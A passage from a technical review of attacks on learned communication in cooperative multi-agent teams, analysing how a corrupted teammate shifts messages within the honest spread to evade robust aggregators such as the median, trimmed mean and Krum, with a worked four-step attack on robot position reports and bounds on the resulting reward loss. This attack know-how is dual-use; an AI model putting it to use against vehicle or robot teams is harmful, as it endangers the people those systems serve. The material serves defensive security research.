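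The spread also changes with the situation. *Multi-Agent Image Classification via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents that each see part of a handwritten digit and exchange messages of 12 numbers. The messages showed no pattern before any communication, but after six steps they had formed a cluster for each digit. Agents looking at the same image therefore probably send more similar messages late in an episode than at the start. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that one network, trained on several StarCraft battles, produced a separate group of messages for a battle with fewer agents. An attacker who measured σ in one task, or early in an episode, could badly misjudge it in another task or a few steps later.

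### Estimating the spread without accomplices

In Baruch and colleagues' example, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation from 24 corrupted workers. A lone corrupted teammate has only one message of its own per step. It can't estimate a standard deviation from that alone, so it needs another source of data.

The attacker's own past messages are the easiest to get, but they measure how one sender varies over time, and the attacker needs to know how senders differ at one moment. Suppose a group of robots moves forward at 1 metre per step. One robot's last 20 position reports have a standard deviation of 5.8 metres, even if the robots never stray more than 2 metres from each other. An attacker who used this figure would send messages far outside the honest spread. A sender's own history can also make the spread look too small. For example, a traffic light on a quiet street may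 report short queues all day while the lights on main roads report long ones.

A corrupted teammate can estimate the spread of honest messages directly from the messages it receives. In the model of Sun and colleagues, every agent receives a message from every other agent at each step, so a corrupted teammate does not need to eavesdrop. *CP-Guard+* (2025), which studies vehicles that combine their sensor data, likewise assumes that the malicious vehicle collects the others' data before it alters its own.

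Timing limits what an attacker can learn from teammates' messages. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies vehicles that exchange data 10 to 20 times a second. The attacker must send its message before it receives the others' data for the same moment, so it relies on earlier messages and its own sensors. Using an estimate that is one step old barely weakens the attack while the scene changes slowly, but the estimate can fail when the scene changes suddenly. The estimate is also less accurate in small teams. For normally distributed values, a standard deviation computed from five messages is typically off by about a third, compared with about 15% for 24 messages.

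An attacker with a copy of the team's encoder can estimate messages it has not received. It guesses what each teammate sees, runs these guesses through the encoder and measures the spread of the outputs. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) points out that attackers often have such a copy, because every vehicle in a shared perception system runs the same model and taking over one vehicle gives the attacker its full architecture and parameters. The accuracy of the estimated spread then depends on how well the attacker guesses the teammates' views.

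The attacker has to measure the mean and standard deviation on the encoder the teammates use, though. Two networks trained separately for the same task may put the same information in different coordinates, so statistics measured on one would be meaningless for the other. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies vehicles that send each other feature maps, the outputs of a middle layer of a neural network, and use them to detect objects. The table gives average precision, a score for object detection with a maximum of 100, when one of two vehicles is corrupted.

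| What the attacker has | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2 |
| A separately trained copy | 81.3 |
| A copy trained to match overheard messages | 72.5 |
| The team's own network | 7.6 |

To match the copy to the overheard messages, Tu and colleagues trained another network to distinguish real messages from imitations, and trained the copy to produce messages that this network would classify as real. The attacker did not need to know what the other vehicle's sensors had detected when it sent each message. These attacks do not use σ, but an attacker trying to estimate σ from a copied encoder would face the same difficulty.

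### Small teams and hidden directions

The attacks on distributed learning mostly involved 25 to 100 workers, but a receiver in a team has far fewer senders. Tu and colleagues test groups of two to seven, and in the two games Sun and colleagues use, each agent receives eight or nine messages. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) uses teams of three and five, and one of up to 20.

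The rule that Baruch and colleagues use to choose z does not work for a group this small. If the formula counts only the honest senders, a lone attacker among five gets a z of 0. Aggregators also differ less in small groups. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that with four senders, the median is the same calculation as a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end.

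A second corrupted teammate makes a large difference in a small team, especially if the two coordinate. Tu and colleagues measured an average precision of 89.9 without an attack. With two of four vehicles corrupted, it fell to 39.0 when each attacker ignored the other and to 28.3 when they chose their changes jointly.

In distributed learning, an attacker can do harm by shifting its gradient in the direction opposite to the average, but the average of teammates' messages doesn't show which direction is harmful. Raising every coordinate of a learned message by one standard deviation might make a receiver brake, or it might have no effect.

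Standen and colleagues look for the direction in the receiver's own network, which they assume the attacker can inspect. Their agents compute a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the future reward if the agent takes it. The simplest attack changes the messages so that the receiver is less likely to take its preferred action, but a well-trained agent often has another action that is nearly as good. Standen and colleagues therefore measure how much each action would cost,

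$$Q_{\text{diff}}(a) = \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a),$$

and push the receiver either towards the most costly action or towards all actions in proportion to their cost. The choice matters for the team's reward, and even these directions are not always harmful, since some of the attacks raised the reward. Standen and colleagues take this as a sign that the Q-values were inaccurate.

An attacker without access to the receiver's network can learn by trial and error which messages work. Blumenkamp and Prorok first train a cooperative team, then freeze its policies and replace one agent with a self-interested one. The new agent tries messages and keeps those that lead the others to act in ways that raise its own reward. This takes many practice episodes with the team or a good simulation of it.

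The attacker's problem is easier when messages have a plain meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the attacker does not know how the victim plans its route, but it can make a neighbouring car seem to drift into the victim's lane and expect the victim to brake.

### Errors that last and errors that pass

Errors in messages sent during training last because they change the receiver's parameters. Lee and Panagou point out that earlier robust methods guarantee only that the agents' parameters end up near the values they would reach without an attack. They also note that it is hard to determine how near.

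An adversarial message sent at run time doesn't change the receiver's policy, so once the attacker stops, the receiver chooses as well as it did before. But it may not be able to undo actions it took during the attack, such as driving a car into a junction.

A receiver's memory can also carry the error forward. Zhang and colleagues study vehicles that track each object from frame to frame and predict where it will go. The attacker shifts a nearby car's apparent position by no more than about half a metre per frame. One such error is harmless, but several in the same direction cause the victim to track a false path and predict a lane change that never happens. The predicted path was off by up to 10 metres on average, and in a driving simulator the victim braked unnecessarily in 75% of the scenarios where the attacker made a car appear to move towards its lane. Agents with recurrent networks,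 which carry a summary of past inputs from step to step, may be open to similar attacks.

### The attack on a position report

A simple team shows how the attack might work at run time. Six robots on a straight road report their positions to a seventh, which heads for the median. One of the six is corrupted, and it hears the other five. The attack then has four steps:

1. Estimate the honest average and spread. At the last step the honest robots reported 12, 15, 18, 24 and 31 metres, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 6.8. All of them move forward by about 1 metre per step, so the average should now be 21.
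2. Choose a direction from the goal. Here the attacker wants the receiver to go too far along the road, so the shift is positive.
3. Choose the shift factor. The head-count formula allows no positive z for one sender among six, so the attacker picks a value that keeps its report between those of honest robots, such as z = 1.
4. Report 21 + 6.8 = 27.8 metres instead of the true position, which is 15, and repeat with new estimates at the next step.

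The honest robots now report 13, 16, 19, 25 and 32 metres. If the corrupted robot told the truth, the median would be 17.5 metres. Its false report raises the median to 22 metres, and even a report of 1,000 metres would not raise it further.

Rounding can block the attack. If the robots report to the nearest 20 metres, the honest reports become 20, 20, 20, 20 and 40, and the corrupted robot's true and false positions both round to 20. Even a report of 40 would leave the median at 20. But rounding can also magnify a false report. If two honest robots report 20 and two report 40, a single corrupted report determines whether the median is 20 or 40 metres.

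Some teams communicate with a small set of symbols instead of numbers on a scale, so a message can't be shifted slightly. In *Learning to cooperate* (2020), a sender guides another agent to a goal, and each of the four available symbols comes to stand for a whole region, such as a room. A false symbol sends the receiver to the wrong room but looks normal, because honest senders use the same symbols. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021), one group of symbols appeared when an agent had opened a red door and its partner needed to open a blue one. A corrupted agent could send one of these symbols too early, and only its timing would be wrong.

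Messages made of symbols often have no average or median. The discrete version of CommNet gives each receiver the set of all symbols sent by any teammate. One corrupted sender can add a symbol to this set no matter how many honest teammates there are, but it can't remove one.

Standen and colleagues compared teams that send each other raw observations with teams that choose among four messages, each a pair of numbers equal to 1 or −1. In the larger of two traffic games, their attack changed the victim's action in 99% of the attacked steps when the team sent observations, and almost never when it used the four messages. They allowed changes of at most 1, but the nearest valid messages are 2 apart, so the attack could never turn one valid message into another. A receiver that rounded to the nearest valid message would remove almost all of these changes.

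Limiting agents to a small set of messages doesn't necessarily reduce the team's reward much. In *ClusterComm* (2024), three agents trained to pass through a bottleneck earned an average reward of 0.60 both with eight possible messages and with unrestricted vectors, compared with 0.52 without communication.

### Two meanings of a small change

In the example of the six robots, the false report is well inside the team's spread but 12.8 metres from the truth. Most published attacks on run-time messages use a different limit: they keep the false message close to the one the sender would honestly have sent. If m is the sender's true message, m′ the false one and μ the honest average, the two limits for a single number are

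$$|m'-m| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad |m'-\mu| \le z\sigma .$$

Neither limit implies the other. With ε = 2 metres, the corrupted robot at 15 metres could report anything from 13 to 17 metres, but not 27.8. If the attacker had corrupted the robot at 32 metres, that robot's true report would already be 3.4 standard deviations above the others' average. Changing it by 2 metres would leave it an outlier, and a median or trimmed mean would give it little or no weight.

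A receiver can notice that a message falls outside the team's spread using only the other messages. It needs some idea of what the sender saw, perhaps from its own sensors, to notice that the message differs from the sender's true one.

Other experiments use looser limits. Sun and colleagues replace messages with random ones from the valid range in some tests, and *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) does the same. The valid range is usually much wider than the current spread, because it covers every message an agent might send in any situation. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* sets no limit on size.

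| Attack | Limit on the false message | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 0.1 in each coordinate | sender's true message |
| Standen and colleagues | total distance of 1 | sender's true message |
| *CP-Guard+* and *CP-uniGuard* | a fixed budget | sender's true message |
| Sun and colleagues, random messages | the valid range | no particular message |
| *Active Defense* | none | – |
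| Baruch and colleagues, on model parameters | zσ in each coordinate | honest average |

Sun and colleagues object to limiting how far an adversarial message can be from the true one, because many realistic deceptions exceed such limits. Replacing one word in a sentence, for instance, can produce a large numerical change and still look natural. In their inventory game, they permute, swap or flip the demand figures that distributors report. Permuted figures are still real demand figures, so they may often fall within the team's spread, but the attack doesn't require them to.

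Attacks within the two limits also exploit different weaknesses. Tu and colleagues found that random noise of up to 0.1 in each coordinate had no effect on object detection, but changes of the same size optimised against the network severely degraded it with two vehicles. The damage came from the network's sensitivity to particular patterns. A shifted position report needs no such pattern, because it exploits the fact that the aggregator tolerates ordinary disagreement.

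No one appears to have published an experiment that sends messages shifted by zσ through a robust aggregator to a team with learned run-time communication. Tu and colleagues come close because they replaced the mean in the receiver's network with a median. With one of six vehicles corrupted, average precision was 76.2 with the mean and 86.3 with the median. The median also did better with only two vehicles, 12.8 against 7.6. The median of two values is normally the same as their mean, so some of the benefit probably has another cause. Tu and colleagues kept the corrupted messages close to the sender's true message, but did not choose them to fit the spread of honest messages. Murimi corrupts traffic lights that also pass on false information through learned communication, but the attack does not fit their messages to the spread either.

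## How far shifted messages can move the aggregate

One false report among six robots moved the median from 17.5 to 22 metres, and no false report could have moved it further. Other robust aggregators also limit how far corrupted messages can move the result. The limit depends on the aggregation rule, the share of corrupted senders and the distribution of honest messages. Extreme corrupted messages reach the limit under some rules, but under others only ordinary-looking ones do.

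### A worst-case measure of error

Allouah and colleagues define the limit in a way that fits any aggregator. Suppose a rule F combines n messages, of which at most f are corrupted. They call F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n messages and any group S of n − f of them,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. The inequality has to hold for every group because the receiver doesn't know which one is honest. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the group, so √κ limits the error in units of the honest standard deviation. With κ = 4, for example, the aggregate always stays within two standard deviations of the honest average. The definition assumes nothing about how honest messages are distributed.

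The table gives the values that Allouah and colleagues proved, with an example of nine senders, two of them corrupted. Their version of Krum ignores the f most distant messages, while the original ignores f + 1.

| Rule | κ | κ for n = 9, f = 2 | Largest error, in σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 3.36 | 1.83 |
| Median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.84 | 2.80 |
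| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 7.84 | 2.80 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 8.40 | 2.90 |
| Lower limit for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The trimmed mean's κ falls towards zero as the corrupted share falls, while κ for the median, the geometric median and Krum stays above a fixed value. The difference appears when the honest senders are evenly split. Suppose half of them report −1 and half report +1, so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. A single corrupted report of +1 creates a majority, and all three rules return +1, an error of one standard deviation however large the team is. The trimmed mean averages almost all the values, so it stays close to 0. Learned messages that fall into separate clusters, like those of the simulated cars in CommNet, could split in this way.

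*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses the same κ for the trimmed mean and calls it order-optimal, so only the constant could improve. But all the values in the table except the last are upper bounds, so the true worst case can be much milder. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the smallest κ for which the inequality holds, and show that some values previously considered tight are loose. They lower Krum's factor of 6 to about 5.83.

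For the median, the exact value follows from a short calculation when n is odd. Corrupted values can push the median up no further than the honest value of rank (n + 1)/2. That value lies furthest from the honest average, in standard deviations, when the (n − 1)/2 honest values below it all coincide and the remaining honest values coincide with it. This gives

$$\kappa^* = \frac{n-1}{n-2f+1},$$

and since the squared errors of separate coordinates simply add up, the same value holds for longer messages. For nine senders with two corrupted, κ* is 1.33 and the largest error is 1.15σ, less than half of the 2.80σ in the table.

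Comparing rules by their published bounds can therefore be misleading. In the same team, MultiKrum has a smaller upper bound than the median, 4.98 against 7.84, when it averages the n − f messages with the lowest scores. But Bareilles and colleagues also prove that MultiKrum's κ* is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f. That is 1.6 here, so MultiKrum's true worst case is worse than the median's.

Allouah and colleagues wrote the definition for training, but it concerns a single round of messages and applies equally at run time. Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, use it where several classifiers answer the same query and a server combines their probabilities for each class. They prove that a trimmed mean picks the same class as the average of the uncorrupted answers if the margin between the two most probable classes in that average is at least

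$$\frac{2\,\sigma_x\left(\sqrt{\kappa n}+\sqrt{f}\right)}{\sqrt{n-f}} ,$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the largest standard deviation of the classifiers' answers for any class. With 17 classifiers, 4 of them corrupted, the margin has to be about 5.6$\sigma_x$. A margin between probabilities can't exceed 1, so the guarantee covers only queries on which the classifiers differ by less than about 0.18. When the top two classes are almost tied, even a tiny error in the aggregate can change the answer.

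Under a coordinate-wise rule, a message of d coordinates moves √d times as far as a single number if every coordinate moves by the same amount.

### Two teams that look the same

Allouah and colleagues prove the last row of the table with one set of messages, in which n − f are 0 and f are 1. If the zeros are the honest messages, the honest variance is zero, so the inequality allows no error and the rule must return 0.

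The receiver would see exactly the same numbers if the ones were honest and f of the zeros were corrupted. The honest group would then consist of n − 2f zeros and f ones, with an average of f/(n − f) and a variance of f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule still returns 0, so

$$\kappa \ge \frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2}=\frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

In this sense, no rule can tell an attacker from an honest minority. A rule that ignores the ones is right in the first team but wrong in the second, where the corrupted senders make the receiver ignore a true minority report just by repeating what most of their teammates send. With one corrupted sender among five, the unavoidable error is 0.58σ. Allouah and colleagues bring the other rules closer to this limit by adding a preliminary step, nearest-neighbour mixing.

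An attacker can also copy an honest participant's message. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from training in which two honest participants and one corrupted one repeatedly adjust a shared number. One honest participant's loss is lowest at σ and the other's at −σ, so the best compromise is 0. The number starts at σ. In each round the first participant sends σ, the second sends a value slightly closer to its own goal, and the corrupted participant copies the first. Two of the three messages are always σ, so the geometric median stays at σ. The error in each round is exactly one honest standard deviation, which is the worst case for a median of three. The corrupted message is always identical to an honest one, so its value alone cannot reveal that it is corrupted.

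Dong and colleagues measure error relative to the most distant honest message instead of the variance. Measured this way, the median's error stays bounded whenever corrupted messages are a minority, because the median then lies within the range of the honest messages.

### The median in a large team

The worst cases above use honest messages that take only two values. When honest messages follow a normal distribution, the median moves less, and a short derivation gives the distance. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, sets it out for a very large sample in which a fraction ε is corrupted. The attacker does most harm by putting all its values on one side. If they all lie at or above a point b, the median is at b when the honest values below b make up half of the total:

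$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b)=\tfrac12, \qquad b=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right),$$

with b in units of σ and Φ the share of a normal population below a given value. The median moves from the middle of the honest messages to their quantile 1/(2(1 − ε)). With a fifth of the senders corrupted, that is the 62.5th percentile.

This assumes that the attacker can't choose whom to corrupt based on what they were about to send. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) also covers a stronger attacker, which it calls malicious. Such an attacker could replace the lowest honest values with high ones, which moves the median to the ½ + ε quantile. An attacker on the communication channels might manage this if it could read the messages before choosing which to alter.

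| Corrupted share ε | Shift of the median | Shift if the attacker picks whom to replace | Error no rule can exclude, for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14σ | 0.25σ | 0.35σ |
| 0.2 | 0.32σ | 0.52σ | 0.58σ |
| 0.4 | 0.97σ | 1.28σ | 1.41σ |

The last column is the square root of f/(n − 2f). It is larger than the other two because it allows for honest messages with a skewed distribution, such as a rare warning among many zeros, which can let an attacker move the aggregate further than normally distributed messages would.

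When honest messages are normally distributed, no rule whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs has a smaller worst-case shift than the median. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) credits this result to a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber. Loh's proof again compares two teams, here with honest messages centred on 0. In the first, the attacker adds values above b, the median's worst-case shift, until the whole set is symmetric around b. It has exactly enough messages to do this because half of the total already lies below b. In the second, a mirror-image attack produces the same set centred on −b. The two sets differ only by a shift of 2b, so the rule's outputs also differ by 2b. The correct output is 0 for both teams, so at least one output must be wrong by at least b. The attacker needs no extreme values, since its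 messages only have to follow the tail of a normal distribution.

The shift grows without limit as the corrupted share approaches one half, but slowly. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the median's error, when k of n values are corrupted and k is between n/5 and n/2, by a constant times

$$\sigma\sqrt{\log\frac{en}{n-2k}} .$$

Even with 49% of the senders corrupted, the formula for b gives a shift of only about 2.1σ.

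Adding senders doesn't reduce the shift if the corrupted share stays the same. In the training problem that Yin and colleagues analyse, the smallest achievable error has one part that shrinks as machines are added and another, proportional to the corrupted share, that falls only if the share falls or each machine's own result becomes more precise. Teammates with different views of the scene can't become more precise in this sense, because their messages would differ even without noise.

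Honest messages with heavier tails give the attacker more room. University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) proves that the median's error is roughly proportional to ε for normal data. For data assumed only to have finite variance, it proves an error bound of order σ√ε for a trimmed mean that removes a 2ε fraction of the data from each end. For small ε, √ε is much larger than ε.

### Whether hiding adds power

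An attacker can shift the median without sending extreme values. If a fifth of the senders are corrupted and all of them report b = 0.32σ, the median moves to b, while the mean moves by only εb = 0.06σ. To move the mean by 0.32σ, the corrupted reports would have to lie at 1.59σ.

An extreme value moves the median or trimmed mean at least as far as one within the normal spread of honest messages would in the same direction. If one sender raises its value, every position in the sorted list either rises or stays the same. The median and the trimmed mean are averages of fixed positions in that list, so they can't fall.

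*Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short proof that any corrupted value that survives the trimming in a trimmed mean lies within the honest range. If a corrupted value is above every honest one, only other corrupted values can be higher, and there are too few of them to keep it from being trimmed. The proof holds even if the honest senders' values follow different distributions, as teammates' messages usually do. Huge corrupted values are therefore always trimmed, and they shift the mean only because low honest values are trimmed along with them, as in the attack of Fang and colleagues.

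The next table shows how far one coordinate of the aggregate moves in a very large team when honest messages are normally distributed and the corrupted fifth of senders all report the same value. The trimmed mean drops the highest fifth and the lowest fifth of the values and averages the rest. The mean around the median averages the four fifths of the values closest to the median.

| Corrupted value, above the honest average | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean around the median | Krum |
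|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32σ | 0.06σ | 0.32σ | 0.11σ | 0.22σ | 0.15σ |
| 0.67σ | 0.13σ | 0.32σ | 0.22σ | 0.31σ | 0.31σ |
| 1σ | 0.20σ | 0.32σ | 0.31σ | 0.39σ | 0.44σ |
| 2σ | 0.40σ | 0.32σ | 0.41σ | 0.32σ | 0.78σ |
| Very large | unlimited | 0.32σ | 0.42σ | 0 | 0 |

The trimmed mean moves about 0.22σ when an attacker stays hidden by keeping the corrupted values at the honest 75th percentile (0.67σ above the mean). That is slightly more than half as far as it moves when the values are huge. Values at 2σ move it almost as far as huge ones, but fewer than 3% of honest messages lie that high.

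Krum and the mean around the median ignore huge values and return the honest average, but moderate values move them further than any value can move the median. The mean around the median shifts most, by about 0.53σ, when the corrupted value is near 1.5σ. Above that point the receiver starts to drop the corrupted values and the shift shrinks. Krum's output moves with the corrupted values until they reach about 2σ, and beyond that Krum ignores them. With long messages Krum can do worse than the table shows, since it may return the shifted vector itself.

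MultiKrum is also more vulnerable to moderate values. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which considers groups of hospitals that train a model together, has MultiKrum average n − f messages, as in the original experiments. Suppose nine traffic lights report queues to a receiver that does the same. Five honest lights report 10 cars and two report none, so the honest average is 7.1. Two corrupted lights can choose what to report:

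- If they report 100 cars, MultiKrum drops both reports and returns exactly 7.1.
- If they report 19, they are closer to the five reports of 10 than the honest zeros are. MultiKrum drops the two zeros and returns 12.6.

The example adapts the construction Bareilles and colleagues use to prove their lower bound. A report of 19 is still 2.6 standard deviations above the honest average, so it is not hidden in the usual sense, but it only has to look less unusual than the most unusual honest reports.

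Bulyan never selects huge values, but its first stage can raise the share of corrupted messages that stay within the normal spread, as in the attack of Baruch and colleagues. If a fifth of the senders are corrupted and the first stage selects all their messages, those messages make up a third of the selection. The median of the selection can then be as high as 0.67σ, provided that the selected honest messages are typical in that coordinate. If the corrupted senders all report that value, Bulyan returns it.

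Staying within the normal spread also helps an attacker when the receiver raises an alarm at unusual messages, whichever rule the receiver uses to combine them. The attacker then shifts the trimmed mean less than it could with unusual messages, but it can repeat the shift.

Allouah and colleagues tested the basic rules against five attacks, using distributed learning rather than a team of agents. They trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them corrupted, and made the honest workers' data very different from each other's. The table shows the highest accuracy each model reached. With no corrupted workers, the highest accuracy was 98%. In sign flipping, corrupted workers reverse their gradients, and in label flipping they train on wrong labels.

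| Rule | A Little Is Enough (%) | Inner-product manipulation (%) | Sign flipping (%) | Label flipping (%) | Copying an honest worker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 10.3 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 86.8 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 65.6 | 57.9 | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| Median | 68.7 | 19.5 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 64.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 | 70.0 | 27.5 | 36.9 | 89.8 |

A Little Is Enough reduced Krum's accuracy to the level of guessing among ten digits, but it was the mildest of the five attacks against the median and the second mildest against the trimmed mean. These results fit the calculation but don't confirm it, because the attacks also differ in direction. Sign flipping and inner-product manipulation push against the gradient, whereas A Little Is Enough shifts every coordinate by a multiple of that coordinate's spread. Accuracy also varied between repeated runs, often by 7 points or more.

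### Teams of three to nine senders

The formula for b describes a very large team. The University of Washington notes give a bound for finite samples, in which the probability that the median is off by more than tσ is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-2n\left(\Phi(t)-\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)^2\right).$$

For a thousand senders with a fifth corrupted, this bound puts the chance of an error above 0.7σ at less than 0.3%. For nine senders with two corrupted, the bound on the chance of an error above 1σ is greater than 1, so it is useless.

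In a small team, it is easier to find the median's shift by counting positions. If one of five senders is corrupted and sends a value above the four honest ones, the median is the third smallest honest value. When honest values are normally distributed, that value is on average 0.30σ above the mean. The table gives such averages for several teams, with the corrupted values above all the honest ones. The trimmed mean removes as many values from each end as there are corrupted senders.

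| Senders | Corrupted | Shift of the median | Shift of the trimmed mean | Large-team formula for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.56σ | 0.56σ | 0.67σ |
| 5 | 1 | 0.30σ | 0.34σ | 0.32σ |
| 5 | 2 | 0.85σ | 0.85σ | 0.97σ |
| 9 | 1 | 0.15σ | 0.20σ | 0.16σ |
| 9 | 2 | 0.35σ | 0.42σ | 0.37σ |
| 9 | 3 | 0.64σ | 0.70σ | 0.67σ |
| 9 | 4 | 1.16σ | 1.16σ | 1.28σ |

The large-team formula is a good approximation even here, though it slightly overstates the shift. Each additional corrupted sender moves the median more than the one before. Among nine senders, the first moves it by 0.15σ and the fourth adds another 0.52σ, because the median is then the highest honest value.

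These figures are averages over many rounds. With one corrupted sender among five, the median exceeds that round's honest average by a mean of 0.30σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.33σ. In some rounds the attack achieves nothing, and in others the median ends up more than half a standard deviation too high. The attack always pushes in the same direction, so averaging over time won't cancel it out.

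One attacker among five senders can get most of this effect with an ordinary-looking message. The median moves even if no honest value lies beyond the false one, although the head-count formula of Baruch and colleagues allows the attacker no shift. A message at 1σ has the same effect as a huge one whenever at least three of the four honest values lie below it, which happens in about 88% of rounds. The figure is about 91% for two corrupted senders among nine, but only 42% for four among nine, because the false messages must then be above every honest one to have their full effect.

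### When some messages don't arrive

All these figures depend on the corrupted share among the messages a receiver actually gets. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, study networks that include satellites, where many clients are out of contact in any given round. If N clients include f corrupted ones and a random k of them take part, the probability that exactly i of the participants are corrupted is

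$$P(i)=\frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}} .$$

The same formula applies to a receiver that gets only some of its teammates' messages. Suppose two of ten teammates are corrupted. If five messages arrive, the corrupted ones can't be a majority. If only three arrive, chosen at random, both corrupted ones are among them with probability 8/120, or about 7%. The median then lies between the attacker's two messages, so the attacker controls it to within the gap between them. If three random messages arrive at every step, this happens at least once in 20 steps with probability about 75%.

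That calculation assumes each step is independent of the last. Maric and Abbas point out that satellites come into view on a schedule, which links successive rounds. Robots that move slowly in and out of radio range would probably also stay in the same unlucky group for several steps, so bad steps would come in runs.

Corrupted teammates may also be more reliable senders than honest ones. If corrupted clients take part with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$, Maric and Abbas give the expected corrupted share as

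$$\frac{f\,p_B}{f\,p_B+(N-f)\,p_H}.$$

If two corrupted teammates among ten always send and each honest one gets through half the time, the corrupted share of received messages rises from a fifth to a third. In a large team with the same shares, the median's shift would rise from 0.32σ to 0.67σ. The attacker could also stay silent when many honest messages arrive and send only when few do.

Missing messages also weaken rules that allow for a fixed number of corrupted senders. The original Krum needs at least 2f + 3 messages for its guarantee, which is seven when f = 2. A trimmed mean that removes two values from each end has nothing left to average if only four messages arrive. If the receiver trims less, the number removed from each end may be smaller than the number of corrupted values. Maric and Abbas stress that an attack does not necessarily succeed in a round where the guarantee fails,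 since success also depends on what the attacker sends and how far apart the honest messages are.

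## How a shifted aggregate costs the team reward

A shifted aggregate lowers the team's reward only when it changes the receiver's action. With two corrupted senders among nine, the median moves by about 0.35σ on average. The harm depends on how close the receiver was to choosing another action and how much worse that action is.

### When a shift changes an action

Many cooperative agents choose among a few actions, such as braking and driving on, and take the one with the highest estimated value. Let Q(a, m) be the value a receiver gives to action a when the combined message is m and its own observations stay the same. If a* is its best action under the honest aggregate m, its decision margin is the gap to the second-best action:

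$$\Delta = Q(a^*, m) - \max_{a\neq a^*} Q(a, m).$$

This is the smallest $Q_{\text{diff}}$, in the notation of Standen and colleagues, among the actions that the receiver rejects.

The sensitivity constant L limits how fast the values respond to the message:

$$|Q(a,m)-Q(a,m')| \le L\,\lVert m-m'\rVert \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

If an attack moves the aggregate by δ, the value of the best action falls by at most L‖δ‖ and the value of any other action rises by at most as much. The action can therefore change only if

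$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{\Delta}{2L}.$$

Suppose a car at a junction values braking at 5.0 and driving on at 4.4, and each value changes by at most 0.5 for each metre of error in another car's reported position. The gap of 0.6 can then shrink by at most 1.0 per metre, so the aggregate has to move at least 0.6 metres to change the decision. If honest reports have a standard deviation (σ) of 1 metre, a median shift of 0.35σ is 0.35 metres, which is too small. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, the shift is 0.7 metres and the car might drive on. It might still brake, because the shift could raise both values together or widen the gap.

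An agent that chooses from a continuous range, such as steering angles, has no such threshold, so a small shift causes a small error at every step.

For long messages, the direction of the shift can matter more than its size. To a first approximation, changing coordinate k by $\delta_k$ changes the gap between two actions by $g_k\delta_k$, where $g_k$ is the slope of the gap in that coordinate. Suppose all d slopes have size g but mixed signs, and each coordinate can change by at most e. Random changes between −e and e mostly cancel out and typically alter the gap by about $ge\sqrt{d/3}$. Changes of size e whose signs match the slopes alter it by $ged$, which is $\sqrt{3d}$ times as much, or about 170 times as much with 10,000 coordinates.

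The basic attack of Baruch and colleagues adds zσ with the same sign in every coordinate, so its effects on a learned message would probably cancel out much as those of random noise do. An attacker who knew the slopes could choose the sign for each coordinate separately and still stay within the honest spread. A coordinate-wise median would shrink these shifts, but on average each coordinate would still move in the direction the attacker chose.

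### From changed actions to lost return

The performance-difference formula, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, converts changed actions into lost return. Let π be the team's policy with honest messages and π′ its behaviour under attack. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(V^{\pi}(s_t)-Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right)\right],$$

where J is the expected return, $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ the value of carrying on from state $s_t$ without an attack, and $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ the value of taking the attacked action once and then carrying on without an attack. Each bracket is the cost of one decision. If a share p of decisions changes and each change costs c on average, the loss is

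$$\frac{p\,c}{1-\gamma}.$$

A team that earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.95 has a return of 20. If an attack changes 10% of the team's decisions and each change lowers the reward by 0.3 points on average, the team loses 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6 points, or 3% of its return. If each change lowers the reward by 3 points, the team loses 30% of its return.

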